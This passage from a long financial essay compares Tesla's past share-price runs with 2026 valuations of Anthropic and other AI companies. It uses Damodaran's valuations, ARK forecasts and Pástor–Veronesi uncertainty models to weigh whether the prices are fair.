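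If we interpolate between his two cases, the price at which he sold required operating profit of very roughly $21 billion in 2030. Tesla could earn that on revenue of $175 billion at a 12% margin, or $130 billion at 16%. Revenue would have to grow about 13% a year from its 2025 level to reach $175 billion, which seems possible. Operating profit is much further behind, at an annualized $2.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

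The shares kept rising after he sold. Cornell's *Making Sense of Tesla's Run-up* (2021) examined the period from December 2019 to April 2021, when the price rose more than tenfold, adding over $600 billion to shareholders' wealth. Cornell concluded that news about the economy, the car industry or Tesla could not explain the rise.

During those months of the pandemic, Tesla kept making and selling cars while older carmakers shut factories, as Damodaran pointed out in *Tesla at a Trillion*. He also lowered his estimate of Tesla's cost of capital, the average return its investors and lenders require, from 7% to 6%. Both changes raise the value of a growing company, but it is hard to get close to a tenfold increase from them.

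By December 2026, people who had bought Tesla shares at $42.67 had 8.6 times their money, compared with about 2.4 times for the S&P 500. But by the end of 2020, eleven months after that purchase, the shares had already reached about $235. People who bought at that price had gained 57% by December 2026, while money in the index had slightly more than doubled.

### The 2021 peak

From 8 October to 4 November 2021, Tesla's shares rose 57% to $410 ($1,230), which valued the company at about $1.2 trillion. *The trillion-dollar Tesla gamble* (Tully, 2021) attributes the rise to a good quarterly report and an announcement by the car-rental company Hertz that it would buy 100,000 Teslas. Musk, Tesla's chief executive, called the reaction strange because the company's difficulty was making enough cars, not finding buyers.

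The research firm New Constructs calculated that Tesla would need 155 orders the size of Hertz's, or 15.5 million cars, to reach the sales its share price implied. Its head, David Trainer, elsewhere estimated that a $1 trillion valuation required sales of almost 31 million cars a year by 2030, as WhichCar reported. The second estimate is twice the first, which is unsurprising because the result depends heavily on the assumed profit per car. Carmakers sold 73 million passenger vehicles worldwide in 2020, according to industry figures in Fortune (2021), so even the lower estimate equals about a fifth of that total.

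Damodaran estimated that Tesla's price required revenue of $600 billion to $800 billion, with margins above 20%. He himself forecast revenue of about $400 billion in 2032, at a 16% margin, from sales of more than ten million cars a year. Even starting from the third quarter's annualized revenue of $112 billion, Tesla would need to grow by 32% a year for six years to reach $600 billion. Its operating margin in that quarter was 2.6%.

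The share price fell by roughly three-quarters from its peak, to near $100 around the end of 2022, and then recovered. The shares closed at $410.65 on Friday 4 December 2026, so a buyer at the peak had just broken even after five years, but the price fell 10% the following Monday.

### Forecasts for 2025

In March 2021, ARK Invest, a fund company known for large bets on technology shares, published a detailed forecast of Tesla's business in 2025. CleanTechnica's *Diving Into Ark Invest’s Tesla 2025 Analysis* (2021) reproduced its low and high cases. Each revenue figure below is the total for the separate businesses in that case.

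| | ARK's low case | ARK's high case | What happened in 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cars sold | 5 million | 10 million | 1.64 million |
| Revenue | $299 billion | $700 billion | $94.8 billion |
| Of which driverless taxis | None | $327 billion | Negligible |
| Share price | $500 | $1,333 | $450 at year end |

Tesla finished the year with less than a third of the revenue in ARK's low case, but its share price was 90% of the low-case figure. The shares briefly traded at $499 in December 2025. An investor who checked only the price might have concluded that ARK's analysis was sound, even though its revenue forecast was far too high.

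Tesla took longer to miss its own target. Musk expected deliveries to grow by 40% to 50% a year through 2030, 24/7 Wall St. (2021) reported. Starting from 500,000 cars in 2020, that would mean between 14 million and 29 million in 2030. Growth of 50% a year required 1.69 million deliveries in 2023, and Tesla made 1.81 million. The same rate required 3.8 million in 2025, but deliveries fell in both 2024 and 2025, and the 2025 total was less than half that.

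Tesla's results at the end of 2023, compared with the target, were good reason to call its growth claims vindicated, but by then the problem was demand. In the first quarter of 2024, Tesla reported producing over 433,000 vehicles and delivering about 387,000.

### From cars to robotaxis and robots

In *Tesla* (September 2013), Damodaran tried to state the optimists' case fairly. Tesla might combine Ford's revenue with Porsche's margins, supply batteries and drivetrains to other carmakers, or build such a good charging network that buyers of electric cars would choose it by default. These were all ways of making money from electric cars, but six months later some investors had added batteries for homes and power companies to the case.

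In ARK's 2021 forecast for 2025, driverless taxis, or robotaxis, supplied almost half the revenue in the high case and none in the low case. In June 2024, when Tesla's deliveries were no longer growing, *ARK’s Expected Value For Tesla In 2029* (Keeney, Korus and Maguire, 2024) forecast a share price of $2,600. Robotaxis accounted for 87% of that target, and without them it would be about $350, according to Fortune (2024). Unlike in 2021, ARK's low case also assumed that robotaxis would succeed.

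Damodaran changed his approach too. Until 2023 he valued Tesla as a car company and accounted for everything else by assuming a higher margin. In November 2023 he valued its car, energy, software and robotaxi businesses separately, and reached about $180 a share. He left out humanoid robots, which Musk had been promoting since at least January 2022, because he thought the company already had enough to do.

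By autumn 2026 investors had another reason to buy Tesla shares, unrelated to the company's products. Tesla and SpaceX, which Musk also runs, confirmed merger talks in October, and analysts saw a possible takeover premium as a main source of optimism about the shares, according to MarketWatch's *Tesla's stock slides as SpaceX merger talks are called off* (2026). The talks ended on 7 December over a disagreement about price, which caused Tesla's shares to fall 10% that day.

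Robotaxis and robots still earn Tesla very little. 苏 (2026) reports in *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华”* that Tesla's driverless miles grew eightfold in a quarter to 2 million, worth perhaps $6 million in fares, but judges the new businesses too small to change Tesla's finances. ARK's high case for 2025 would have required about 1.1 trillion passenger miles a year, if riders paid $1 a mile and Tesla kept 30%, as CleanTechnica assumed. Optimus has only just entered production and has probably earned close to nothing.

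Tesla's research and development spending rose 69% in a year, to $2.76 billion in the third quarter, and its capital expenditure more than doubled, to $4.73 billion.

### Valuable options or a changing story

On one reading, investors understood Tesla better than its critics did. A company with capable engineers, loyal customers and an ambitious chief executive has a chance of entering businesses that nobody can yet forecast, and that chance is worth paying for. Damodaran accepted part of this in 2023, when he wrote that Tesla's possible new businesses added value he had not included. He had also come to see its robotaxi business as plausible rather than merely possible.

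A high share price also helps a company earn the revenue that would justify it. Damodaran described two ways this worked for Tesla in 2020: lenders holding convertible bonds took shares instead of repayment, and the company could raise money for growth by issuing fewer new shares. Some of Tesla's later revenue may therefore exist because investors had overpaid for its shares.

On the other reading, investors and Musk replaced each disappointing story with a bigger one. Trainer argued this in January 2022, saying that none of the Cybertruck pickup, self-driving software, new batteries, solar panels or robots had produced meaningful profits (Fortune, 2022). Damodaran (2016) called Tesla a "story stock", whose price can change sharply on minor news or none because it depends on what investors believe the business could become. Those beliefs may reflect real opportunities or wishful thinking.

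The timing gives some support to the sceptical reading. In 2021 investors could justify a high price partly by expecting Tesla to sell ten million cars or more a year. By the end of 2024 Tesla's car sales had stopped growing, yet its market capitalisation was higher than at the end of 2021. Investors must have raised their valuation of everything other than cars by hundreds of billions of dollars before Tesla carried its first robotaxi passengers in June 2025.

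Investors are supposed to anticipate future revenue. Cheaper and better AI made driverless cars more likely during those years, and Waymo, a rival owned by Alphabet, was already carrying paying passengers without drivers, so it is reasonable that Tesla's chances in robotaxis were worth more in 2024 than in 2021. It seems less likely that their value rose by just enough to replace the lost car sales. Part of the share price probably held up because shareholders wanted a reason to keep their shares, but Tesla's accounts don't show how much.

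### The three tests

The answers below apply the three tests of whether a price was realised, as of 7 December 2026. The revenue required by the March 2013 price is an inference. Damodaran's forecast of $65 billion in revenue supported a price almost twice the March 2013 price, so the March 2013 price required less revenue than that.

| Bought | Price | Revenue needed | Revenue arrived? | Market value held? | $1 in Tesla became | $1 in the S&P 500 became |
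| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| March 2013 | $2.44 | Under $65 billion by 2023 | Yes | Yes | $151 | $5.90 |
| March 2014 | $14.67 | Over $150 billion by 2024 | Probably not | Yes | $25 | $4.80 |
| January 2020 | $42.67 | About $175 billion by 2030 | Not yet due | Yes | $8.60 | $2.40 |
| November 2021 | $410 | $600 billion to $800 billion by about 2032 | Not yet due | Yes | $0.90 | $1.65 |

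Only the March 2013 price clearly passes every test. The March 2014 price is like that of Cedar, the invented company that missed its revenue target but whose shareholders still beat the market.

The November 2021 price passes the market-value test, although investors who bought at that price lost money. When the shares returned to their old peak on 4 December, Tesla had a third more shares than in 2021, so its market capitalisation was a third higher, at $1.62 trillion.

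The early buyers' returns also depend on what investors pay now. Tesla's price-to-sales multiple was about 13 in March 2014 and is about 13 today, although revenue is more than fifty times as large. Normally a multiple falls as a company matures. If investors today valued Tesla at 2 times sales, about twice General Motors' multiple when it passed $10 billion, the shares would be worth $57. The March 2014 buyer would then have 3.9 times their money, less than they would have had from the index.

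To match the index, the 2014 buyer needs Tesla to trade at about 2.5 times sales, and the January 2020 buyer needs about 3.7 times. Both could have sold at much higher multiples, and anyone who did has realized the profit. For those still holding, the profit depends on new buyers who expect revenue of around $1 trillion in the mid-2030s, or more if margins stay low. Tesla has not yet earned the revenue that would justify the 2014 price without such buyers.

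### What one famous company can show

Tesla shows that an expensive share can be a very good investment even when a careful analyst thinks it is worth less than half its price. It also shows that a price can stay high for more than a decade without the revenue it seemed to require. Tesla is therefore evidence against the claim that a company trading at 13 times sales must soon disappoint its shareholders.

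Tesla's example cannot show how often such a purchase works out, because people cite Tesla for its success and rarely remember similar companies that failed. If investors in 2014 had put $1 billion into each of 20 companies with equally exciting prospects, and one had risen 25-fold while the other 19 failed, they would have $25 billion. That is a gain of 25% in almost 13 years, while the same $20 billion invested in the S&P 500 would have grown to about $96 billion.

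Tesla itself might have failed. Damodaran put the chance of this at 10% in 2013 and 20% in 2019, when the company had heavy debts and was losing money. Its survival is only weak evidence that he was too pessimistic, because a company with a 20% chance of failing survives four times out of five.

The same reasoning applies to his January 2020 valuation. His simulation put the market price near the 90th percentile, giving Tesla roughly a one-in-ten chance of being worth more. If he had estimated the same odds for a hundred companies and the odds were accurate, about ten would have turned out to be worth more than their price, and commentators would probably have cited those ten as mistakes.

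The four purchase dates are not independent cases either, because they involve the same company and all four returns depend on the same closing price in December 2026. A critic who starts in November 2021 is selecting evidence just as much as an admirer who starts in March 2013.

To learn what usually happens, one would have to choose companies by their price at the start, before knowing the results, and follow all of them, including those that failed or were bought by larger companies.

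## The case that the prices are fair

The case for today's AI prices starts with Anthropic's revenue, which has grown at least as fast as its valuation, whereas Tesla's market capitalisation rose far faster than its revenue in 2020. Anthropic's valuation rose about fivefold between February and December 2026, from $380 billion to $1.98 trillion fully diluted. Its run-rate revenue rose nearly sixfold, from $14 billion in February, according to AIgazine, to $81 billion by October, according to the forecasting company FutureSearch.

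People who think the prices are fair also argue that a realistic forecast supports them, and that uncertainty about growth can make a company worth more.

### How a high multiple falls

Investors valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion in March 2025, according to The Irish Times' *The AI bubble question* (2026). That was 13 times its revenue for all of 2025, but less than one year's revenue at the $68 billion annual rate it reached by the third quarter of 2026. Investors who bought in at a $380 billion valuation in February 2026 paid 27 times annualized revenue. Eight months later, the same valuation was less than 5 times annualized revenue.

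Someone who buys now hopes for a similar but slower fall. The table below assumes that Anthropic's quarterly revenue keeps rising by $5.4 billion every quarter, as it did in the third quarter of 2026. It also assumes that the number of shares stays the same and that the share price rises by 10% a year, a normal return for a risky stock.

| | Trailing revenue | Market capitalisation (basic) | Price-to-sales multiple |
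| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Now | $35 billion | $1.47 trillion | 42 |
| After one year | $122 billion | $1.62 trillion | 13 |
| After two years | $208 billion | $1.78 trillion | 8.5 |

The multiple falls by four-fifths even though shareholders earn 10% a year and growth slows to 71% in the second year. If revenue stayed at $17 billion a quarter, the multiple after two years would be 26, and the price would probably have collapsed long before then.

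Before the listing, investors were already applying their multiples to forecast 2028 revenue of $190 billion to $200 billion, according to a report carried by Euronext. On that basis, a $2 trillion valuation is about 10 times sales. Anthropic would reach the middle of the range if its quarterly revenue rose by $4.2 billion each quarter, which is less than the increase in its disappointing third quarter.

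Profit could catch up too. Gerut (2026) reported that Anthropic would need to earn $59 billion to $79 billion a year to be worth $2 trillion at the price-to-earnings multiples of the Nasdaq-100, an index of large, mostly technology companies. Revenue of $200 billion at a 30% net margin would produce $60 billion in profit. On those assumptions, Anthropic would be priced like an ordinary large technology company by 2028, but it has never had a margin close to 30%.

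Some investors adjust for growth when they compare multiples. In spring 2026, Tunguz calculated in *Anthropic grew from $1B to $30B in 15 months* that Anthropic's price was 17 times its expected revenue for the next twelve months, with growth of 165%. Palantir, which sells data-analysis software, traded at 49 times with growth of 62%, and Cloudflare, which runs network services for websites, at 23 times with growth of 29%. Dividing each multiple by the growth rate gives 0.79 for both Palantir and Cloudflare but only 0.10 for Anthropic.

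Tunguz, a venture investor, expected Anthropic to take in about $50 billion over those twelve months. It booked $28.5 billion in the second and third quarters alone, so the estimate was probably too low and Anthropic was cheaper than it looked. Tunguz attributed the discount to Anthropic's large capital needs and the possibility that it would turn out to be a low-margin utility instead of a high-margin software company.

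### Whether the early growth lasts

A growth-adjusted multiple uses only one year's growth, but a company's value depends on growth over many years. If Anthropic grew 165% in one year and 10% a year afterwards, its revenue after five years would be 3.9 times as large. Over the same period, Cloudflare's revenue would grow to 3.6 times its current size at a steady 29% a year, and Palantir's to 11 times at 62%. Palantir may also be overpriced, in which case Anthropic could be much cheaper than Palantir and still be too expensive.

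Anthropic's early growth may not be a good guide to its future growth. R&D World points out that the company's best quarter came during a brief fashion for "tokenmaxxing", when some companies encouraged staff to use as much AI as possible with few controls on cost. Many of them soon stopped. Damodaran notes that five customers supply a quarter of Anthropic's revenue and that businesses may cut their AI spending in a recession, though no one has yet seen how they behave in one.

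Anthropic's revenue grew twelvefold in a year, but its basic market capitalisation requires growth of only about 29% a year for ten years. This comparison doesn't show how often large companies have sustained that rate. Investors who allowed for a sharp slowdown have also been too cautious so far. In January 2026 the investment firm Coatue forecast that Anthropic would have revenue of $18 billion that year and end it with a run-rate of $30 billion (Newcomer, 2026, *Coatue Projected $1.995 Trillion Valuation for Anthropic in 2030*). Anthropic passed the run-rate forecast in the spring and the revenue forecast before the end of the third quarter.

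Coatue expected Anthropic to be worth $1.995 trillion in 2030, but its fully diluted value had already reached $1.98 trillion by December 2026. People who bought in January got four years' expected gains in eleven months. Anthropic would now have to beat the old forecast by a wide margin for new buyers to earn a normal return.

Forecasters of the listing had the same experience. In April, FutureSearch (2026) gave only a one-in-ten chance of a first-day market capitalisation above $1.04 trillion, and the actual figure was about $1.3 trillion. Its forecast had risen within a week that month because Anthropic announced a run-rate of $30 billion, up from $19 billion. If one announcement can change a careful forecast that much, investors probably know little about what revenue will be in 2036.

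### Damodaran's valuation of Anthropic

Damodaran valued Anthropic at $1.48 trillion on 28 October 2026, two days after the company's prospectus. He doesn't always endorse high prices for growth stocks, and he valued Tesla well below its market price in both 2013 and 2020, so his estimate is better evidence for the fair-price view than a similar figure from one of Anthropic's backers would be.

He assumed that revenue would approach $1 trillion in 2036. 金融界 lists his other main inputs as a pre-tax operating margin of 27.5%, a discount rate of 9.74%, and $3 of extra revenue for every dollar invested. At that ratio, increasing revenue from $68 billion to $1 trillion takes about $310 billion of investment.

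A rough reconstruction shows where the $1.48 trillion comes from. Suppose that tax takes a quarter of operating profit, that growth after 2036 is a steady 4% a year, and that the company must retain a fifth of its profit to sustain that growth. Operating profit in 2036 would be $275 billion, or $206 billion after tax. On these assumptions, the company would be worth about $3 trillion at the end of 2036, which is equivalent to $1.18 trillion today. The other $300 billion has to come from cash that Anthropic generates before then and the $114 billion it already held.

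So about four-fifths of the value depends on profits more than ten years away. The next table shows how that part changes with the inputs, including the 2036 revenue in Damodaran's best and worst cases.

| Assumptions | Value today of profits after 2036 |
| --- | --- |
| Damodaran's inputs | $1.18 trillion |
| Revenue of $1.5 trillion | $1.77 trillion |
| Revenue of $200 billion | $0.24 trillion |
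| Operating margin of 20% | $0.86 trillion |
| Discount rate of 11% | $0.86 trillion |
| Margin of 20% and discount rate of 11% | $0.63 trillion |

Nothing in the last three rows is extreme. The discount rate may be the most generous of Damodaran's inputs. It is 4.5 percentage points above the 5.29% yield on ten-year government bonds at the end of September. A year earlier, he used a gap of about 5 points for Nvidia, a highly profitable company. Using the same gap for Anthropic would lower the value of the later profits by about 13%.

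The margin is uncertain in both directions. Damodaran was encouraged that computing costs had fallen from more than 250% of Anthropic's quarterly revenue to 48%. By Sacra's figures, they rose to 58% in the third quarter, mainly because Anthropic bought $5 billion of expensive short-term capacity. If that reflected a temporary shortage, computing costs may start falling again as a share of revenue.

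Other analysts get very different answers from inputs that seem just as reasonable. Chan Ahn, who runs the investment firm Tessera PE, calculated that a $2 trillion price requires revenue of about $725 billion in 2036, according to Webull. Damodaran's August slides had put the figure close to $1.2 trillion, with the same 10% discount rate and a higher margin. Most of the gap comes from what each assumes investors will pay for the company at the end of the forecast. Ahn assumed 25 times yearly cash flow, while Damodaran's figures imply about 14 times after-tax operating profit.

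This is Phalippou's objection that the inputs matter more than the mathematics, and Damodaran accepts much of it. He compared using the prospectus to deciding how much to save for a child's university education from a kindergarten report card, and he invited readers to put in their own numbers. His valuation can't establish that $1.48 trillion is right, but it shows that someone can reach the market price without assuming that AI will take over the whole economy. Revenue of $1 trillion is less than 1% of current world output. It is also about 3% of the $30 trillion market that Anthropic planned to describe to investors, according to Fortune (2026), though such figures are the sales a company would have if it won every possible customer.

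Whether Damodaran's valuation supports the present share price depends on the share count. His $1.48 trillion comes to $110 a share, the price on 1 December, when divided among the 13.4 billion shares outstanding. It comes to $82 when divided among the roughly 18 billion shares in the fully diluted count, close to the $83 at which Anthropic sold its shares. If he left out the money from the share sales, the fully diluted figure would be about $89. The fully diluted count is the better guide for a buyer, so his valuation supports the offer price more clearly than the later market price.

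### Why uncertainty can raise a fair price

Damodaran valued the single path he thought most likely. Lubos Pástor and Pietro Veronesi, finance professors at the University of Chicago, argued that a company's fair price can be well above the value of its most likely path when nobody knows how fast it will grow.

Because growth compounds, a company gains more revenue from growing faster than expected than it loses from growing slower by the same amount. A company that grows 20% a year for ten years ends up with 6.2 times its starting revenue. If it is equally likely to grow 10% or 30% a year, it ends up with either 2.6 or 13.8 times. The average is 8.2 times, so the uncertainty raises expected revenue by a third even though expected growth is still 20% a year.

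The general version assumes that growth will be constant at an unknown rate, which follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ (a measure of spread, such that about two-thirds of outcomes lie within one σ of the mean). After *T* years:

**average revenue = present revenue × e^(μ*T*) × e^(σ²*T*²/2)**

The first exponential is ordinary growth at the expected rate, and the second is the gain from uncertainty. The gain depends on the square of *T* because a mistake about the growth rate repeats every year. If the rate instead varied by 10 points from year to year around a known average, good and bad years would partly cancel, and the gain over ten years would be only 5%.

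| Years of unusual growth | Gain when σ is 5 points | Gain when σ is 10 points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 3% | 13% |
| 10 | 13% | 65% |
| 20 | 65% | 639% |

Anthropic's basic market capitalisation requires average revenue of about $880 billion in ten years. If σ is 10 points, median revenue of about $530 billion is enough to produce that average, and reaching the median takes growth of 23% a year instead of 29%. About two-thirds of outcomes would fall between $200 billion and $1.45 trillion. Damodaran's worst and best cases span nearly the same range, although he put the most likely outcome much higher within it.

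In this example, revenue has a 69% chance of falling short of $880 billion, and the best sixth of outcomes, those above $1.45 trillion, account for half of the average. If the AI market were too small for revenue to exceed $1.45 trillion, the average would drop to about $670 billion and the price would no longer be fair.

### Matching the Nasdaq's peak

*Was There a Nasdaq Bubble in the Late 1990s?* (Pástor and Veronesi, 2004) applies a fuller version of the argument to the Nasdaq, the stock exchange where most American technology companies traded. On 10 March 2000, the day the Nasdaq index peaked, companies on the exchange were worth 8.55 times their book value, which is roughly the money shareholders had put in plus the profits the companies had kept.

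One of their main cases assumes that Nasdaq companies would earn 3 percentage points a year more on their book value than companies on the older exchanges, until competition ended the advantage after an average of 20 years. It also assumes that investors would require 3% a year more from shares in general than from safe bonds. If everyone knew the size of the advantage for certain, the model would give a price of 4.87 times book value. If they were uncertain about its size, with a standard deviation of 3 points, the price would rise to 7.41 times book value. A standard deviation of 3.38 points would match the actual price of 8.55 times.

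Anyone can justify a price by assuming enough uncertainty, so the assumption has to be checked against something other than the price. When investors are very unsure about a company's long-run profitability, each new piece of information should move its share price a lot. With no uncertainty, the model predicted yearly Nasdaq volatility (the standard deviation of returns) of about 25%. With 3.38 points of uncertainty, it predicted 47%. Actual volatility was 41% in March 2000 and averaged 47% over the whole year, so the same assumption explained both how high prices were and how much they moved.

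They also looked at individual companies. The prices of Microsoft, Intel and Dell made sense even if investors expected no advantage over the older companies. Yahoo's price implied a chance of about 1 in 152 that it would be as profitable over the next twelve years as Microsoft had been over the previous twelve, which seems reasonable. Amazon's price was harder to explain, because investors had to expect an advantage of about 10 percentage points a year from a company that was losing more than its book value annually.

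The model can also account for part of the crash. Nasdaq companies' profitability fell from 9% in 1999 to −3% in 2000, and investors who had been very uncertain should have changed their expectations a lot. Pástor and Veronesi calculated that prices should have fallen from 6.9 to 3.4 times book value over the year, and they actually fell to 3.5.

These are impressive matches, but several of the model's inputs can't be observed directly, and they were chosen in combinations that fit. The length of the good years matters most. If competition arrives after 15 years on average, investors must expect an advantage of 5 points instead of 3. If they know it will arrive after exactly 20 years, they must expect about 5.5 points, because some of the value in the main case comes from the chance that the good years last much longer.

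Very unlikely outcomes also account for much of the value. When Pástor and Veronesi removed outcomes more than three standard deviations from Yahoo's expected profitability, their model's valuation fell from 78 to 56 times book value. The high outcomes they removed were fewer than one in 700 of the original outcomes but had made up more than a quarter of the value. Pástor and Veronesi added that raising the uncertainty slightly, from 4.40 to 4.72 points, restores the original value and still fits Yahoo's volatility.

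The volatility check has a weakness too, since high volatility fits either explanation. Speculators who trade on each other's enthusiasm also make prices swing. Pástor and Veronesi claim only that the prices of the late 1990s can be explained without irrationality, not that investors were fully rational. The dot-com companies' later earnings are a different kind of evidence.

### A rise and fall without irrationality

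People dislike risk, so the argument that uncertainty raises a share price works best when investors can spread the risk. Someone with 1% of their savings in an uncertain new industry will barely notice if it fails, so they have little reason to demand a higher return. That changes if the whole economy comes to depend on the industry's technology, because the risk is then harder to spread.

Pástor and Veronesi (2009), in *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices*, built a model around this change. A very small sector begins to use a new technology. Nobody knows how much it will raise productivity, but people learn by watching that sector. If the expected gain comes to outweigh the cost and risk of converting, the rest of the economy adopts the technology permanently.

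Good news then has two effects on the small sector's share prices. It raises expected profits, which pushes prices up. It also makes general adoption more likely, and after adoption everyone's wealth would depend on how well the technology works. Investors could no longer spread that risk, so they require a higher return, which pushes prices down. The first effect is stronger early on and the second is stronger near adoption. Under the paper's main assumptions about how much people dislike risk, uncertainty first raises prices and later lowers them, and the term that lowers them is seven times as large as the one that raised them.

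Pástor and Veronesi simulated 50,000 histories of an economy with a new technology, and the economy adopted it in about 2% of them. In those histories, the new sector's prices rose on average and then fell for about five years, even though the technology had succeeded and every investor was rational. The investors could not have profited by selling early, because they didn't know which technologies would be adopted. Averaged over all 50,000 histories, they earned the return they had expected.

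If this model describes AI, a crash in AI shares would not prove that today's prices were too high. FARFE, the foundation that honoured the 2009 paper, suggests in its *Press Release Announcing the Ninth Ross Prize* that the same pattern may be appearing in AI stocks. But even if prices are fair, the model predicts that shareholders will lose money in exactly those cases where the technology spreads throughout the economy.

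The Nasdaq argument is also harder to apply to AI in 2026, because in the model uncertainty raises prices most when the new sector is very small. AI is no longer small. Anthropic, OpenAI, Tesla, SpaceX and Nvidia together are worth about $9.7 trillion, roughly an eighth as much as the whole American stock market by Fortune's August figures. Many people's savings now depend on AI through index funds, so investors should demand a higher return for its risks.

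A boom and a crash alone would be weak evidence for the model, because share prices rise and fall for many reasons. The model also predicts, more specifically, that beta should rise sharply as general adoption approaches. Beta measures how much a group of shares tends to move when the rest of the market moves by 1%, and the Nasdaq's rose from about 1 in 1997 to 2 in mid-2002. Damodaran (2026) reported in *The AI Trade Deconstructed* that the Nasdaq fell by almost 6% and the S&P 500 by 4% on 5 November 2026. That would be consistent with a high beta, but it is a single day, and the S&P 500 contains many of the same technology companies.

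## The case that the prices are too high

Many critics of AI share prices accept that AI will become a very large business but object that investors have paid for that business several times over. Cornell and Damodaran (2020) argued in *The Big Market Delusion* that a large new market attracts founders and investors who are each too confident of winning. The combined price of the companies then exceeds what the market can justify, even if a few are worth their prices.

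In late 2025, Damodaran wrote in *Market Cap Thresholds and Breakeven Revenues* that AI "clearly fits the big market delusion". His October 2026 valuation of Anthropic at $1.48 trillion is compatible with that view, because the valuation assumes that Anthropic will be one of the winners.

### How plausible prices add up to too much

In late 2025, according to those slides, investors valued OpenAI at $500 billion, Anthropic at $350 billion and xAI at $230 billion. Under the assumptions Damodaran used for Anthropic in August 2026, a company needs about $0.60 of yearly revenue in ten years to justify each dollar of its present value. The last column of the table assumes that customers will then spend $400 billion a year, an invented figure, on such models.

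| Company | Value in late 2025 | Revenue needed in ten years | Share of a $400 billion market |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | $500 billion | $300 billion | 75% |
| Anthropic | $350 billion | $210 billion | 53% |
| xAI | $230 billion | $138 billion | 35% |
| Together | $1,080 billion | $648 billion | 162% |

A leading company could plausibly have any one of these shares, but the three companies can't have them all.

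The percentages also work as probabilities. If one company ends up with the whole market, OpenAI's price is fair only if it has a 75% chance of being that company. The equivalent chance is 53% for Anthropic and 35% for xAI, but the chances of all three can't add up to 162%. Each investor's beliefs can still be consistent, because the people who buy each company's shares are mostly those who believe in that company. Someone who owns all three through a fund will earn less than the required return whichever one wins.

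Cornell and Damodaran blame overconfidence, which is probably common among the people who set the first prices. In Excess Returns' *You Won't Pick the Next Amazon*, Damodaran says that nobody becomes an entrepreneur or a venture capitalist without it. In *The Market is Huge! Revisiting the Big Market Delusion* (2019), he adds that investors usually price young companies on simple numbers such as users or revenue. Investors who do this don't have to estimate a company's future market share and check it against the shares that other companies' investors expect.

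His examples include cannabis. In October 2018 the ten largest listed cannabis companies were together worth more than $48 billion, over 20 times their revenue, and the most optimistic forecasters expected worldwide sales of almost $150 billion by 2024. Cannabis shares lost more than half their value in about a year, although little about the business had changed.

Another of his examples turned out worse for the theory. In August 2015 Damodaran calculated that the listed online-advertising companies would together need $523 billion of revenue in 2025 to justify their share prices. He concluded that investors had overpriced the group, because his optimistic estimate of the whole online advertising market in 2025 was $466 billion. His calculation of the required revenue may have been sound, but his estimate of the market was far too low. In 2025 Alphabet and Meta, Facebook's parent company,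 together reported about $490 billion of advertising revenue. Facebook's 2015 price had required $129 billion, and Meta's total revenue that year was about $201 billion.

### Five trillion dollars a year

Damodaran did the same calculation for AI in August 2026, in *Change is easy, making money off change is difficult!* He put the combined value of companies that sell AI products and services at $5 trillion, which he thought was probably conservative. To justify that value with a 20% operating margin, they would need about $5 trillion of yearly revenue after ten years, or more than $8 trillion after fifteen. Anthropic (fully diluted), OpenAI (at its target valuation) and SpaceX alone now have a combined value of about $5.2 trillion, though SpaceX also sells rocket launches and internet access.

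In November Damodaran estimated current revenue from AI products and services at about $250 billion, including run-rates that companies had leaked. The largest part, from Anthropic and OpenAI, is fairly well established. SemiAnalysis (2026), a research firm that covers chips and AI, put their combined annualised revenue at about $100 billion in the summer. Outside estimates reported by Gerut in August add up to $115 billion, and the two companies' third-quarter revenue times four is $108 billion. The rest is harder to check and may count some money twice, because many smaller companies resell the large companies' models.

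Going from $250 billion to $5 trillion means growing twentyfold, or 35% a year for ten years, across a whole industry.

The sum rightly leaves out Nvidia and the owners of data centres. When a business pays Anthropic, part of the money goes to a cloud provider, which spends part of that on chips. Adding the revenue needed to justify Nvidia's share price would therefore count the same dollars twice. Customers' payments still have to be large enough to cover the profit of every company in the chain.

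The main reply is that much of what companies now spend on labour could go to AI instead. Montgomery Investment Management's *A value investor's framework for AI* (2026), a fund manager's summary of Damodaran's August post, reports that American employees earn about $13 trillion a year and that listed companies worldwide had about $65 trillion of operating costs in 2025. Compared with those totals, $5 trillion looks possible. Damodaran's estimates of the potential market run from under $1 trillion, if AI remains a basic tool in some industries, to over $10 trillion, if it replaces workers broadly around the world.

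Share prices depend on an average across such outcomes. If the only possibilities were $1 trillion and $10 trillion, the larger one would need a 44% chance for the average to reach $5 trillion. By this crude calculation, today's prices are fair only if the broad replacement of workers has nearly an even chance of happening.

Employers will also pay less for AI than for the workers it replaces, or they would have little reason to switch. If AI costs a third as much as the labour, AI companies would have to replace $15 trillion of work a year to earn $5 trillion in revenue. That is more than the whole American payroll today. The figure would be lower, perhaps much lower, if some of the revenue came from work that nobody can afford to hire people to do.

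There is little sign so far of savings on this scale. Slashdot's *AI Delivers 'Zero Financial Payoff' To Most Companies, Economist Says* (2026) quotes the chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, who sees no financial benefit to American companies outside the technology industry. If he is right, many customers are paying for AI in the hope of future gains, and some will eventually stop. But their spending has kept rising, and companies often need years to reorganise around a new technology.

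### New Constructs' $144 billion

New Constructs, which argued in 2021 that Tesla's price was too high, published a much harsher estimate for Anthropic on 6 October 2026. *‘Most ridiculous IPO of 2026’* (Dina, 2026) reports that the firm's lowest scenario values Anthropic at $144 billion, 93% below the $2 trillion then expected for the listing.

All its scenarios seem to assume that revenue grows by 1,000% in 2026, to about $51 billion, and doubles in 2027. In the lowest scenario, revenue then grows 20% a year until 2035 and the after-tax operating margin improves to 20%, which gives a profit of $89 billion. Growth of 36% a year raises the valuation to $1.1 trillion. To justify a $2 trillion valuation, revenue would have to grow 56% a year and reach $3.6 trillion, with a 10% margin from the start.

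The 1,000% sounds absurd, but Anthropic will reach it if its fourth-quarter revenue merely matches the third quarter's.

The $3.6 trillion revenue figure depends on the 10% margin, which gives a profit of $358 billion. Damodaran's $1.2 trillion of revenue at a 30% margin gives $360 billion. The profit needed to justify a $2 trillion price is thus almost the same in both calculations, but the revenue needed to earn it differs because the margins do. New Constructs expects low margins because open-source models make it hard to charge much for closed ones.

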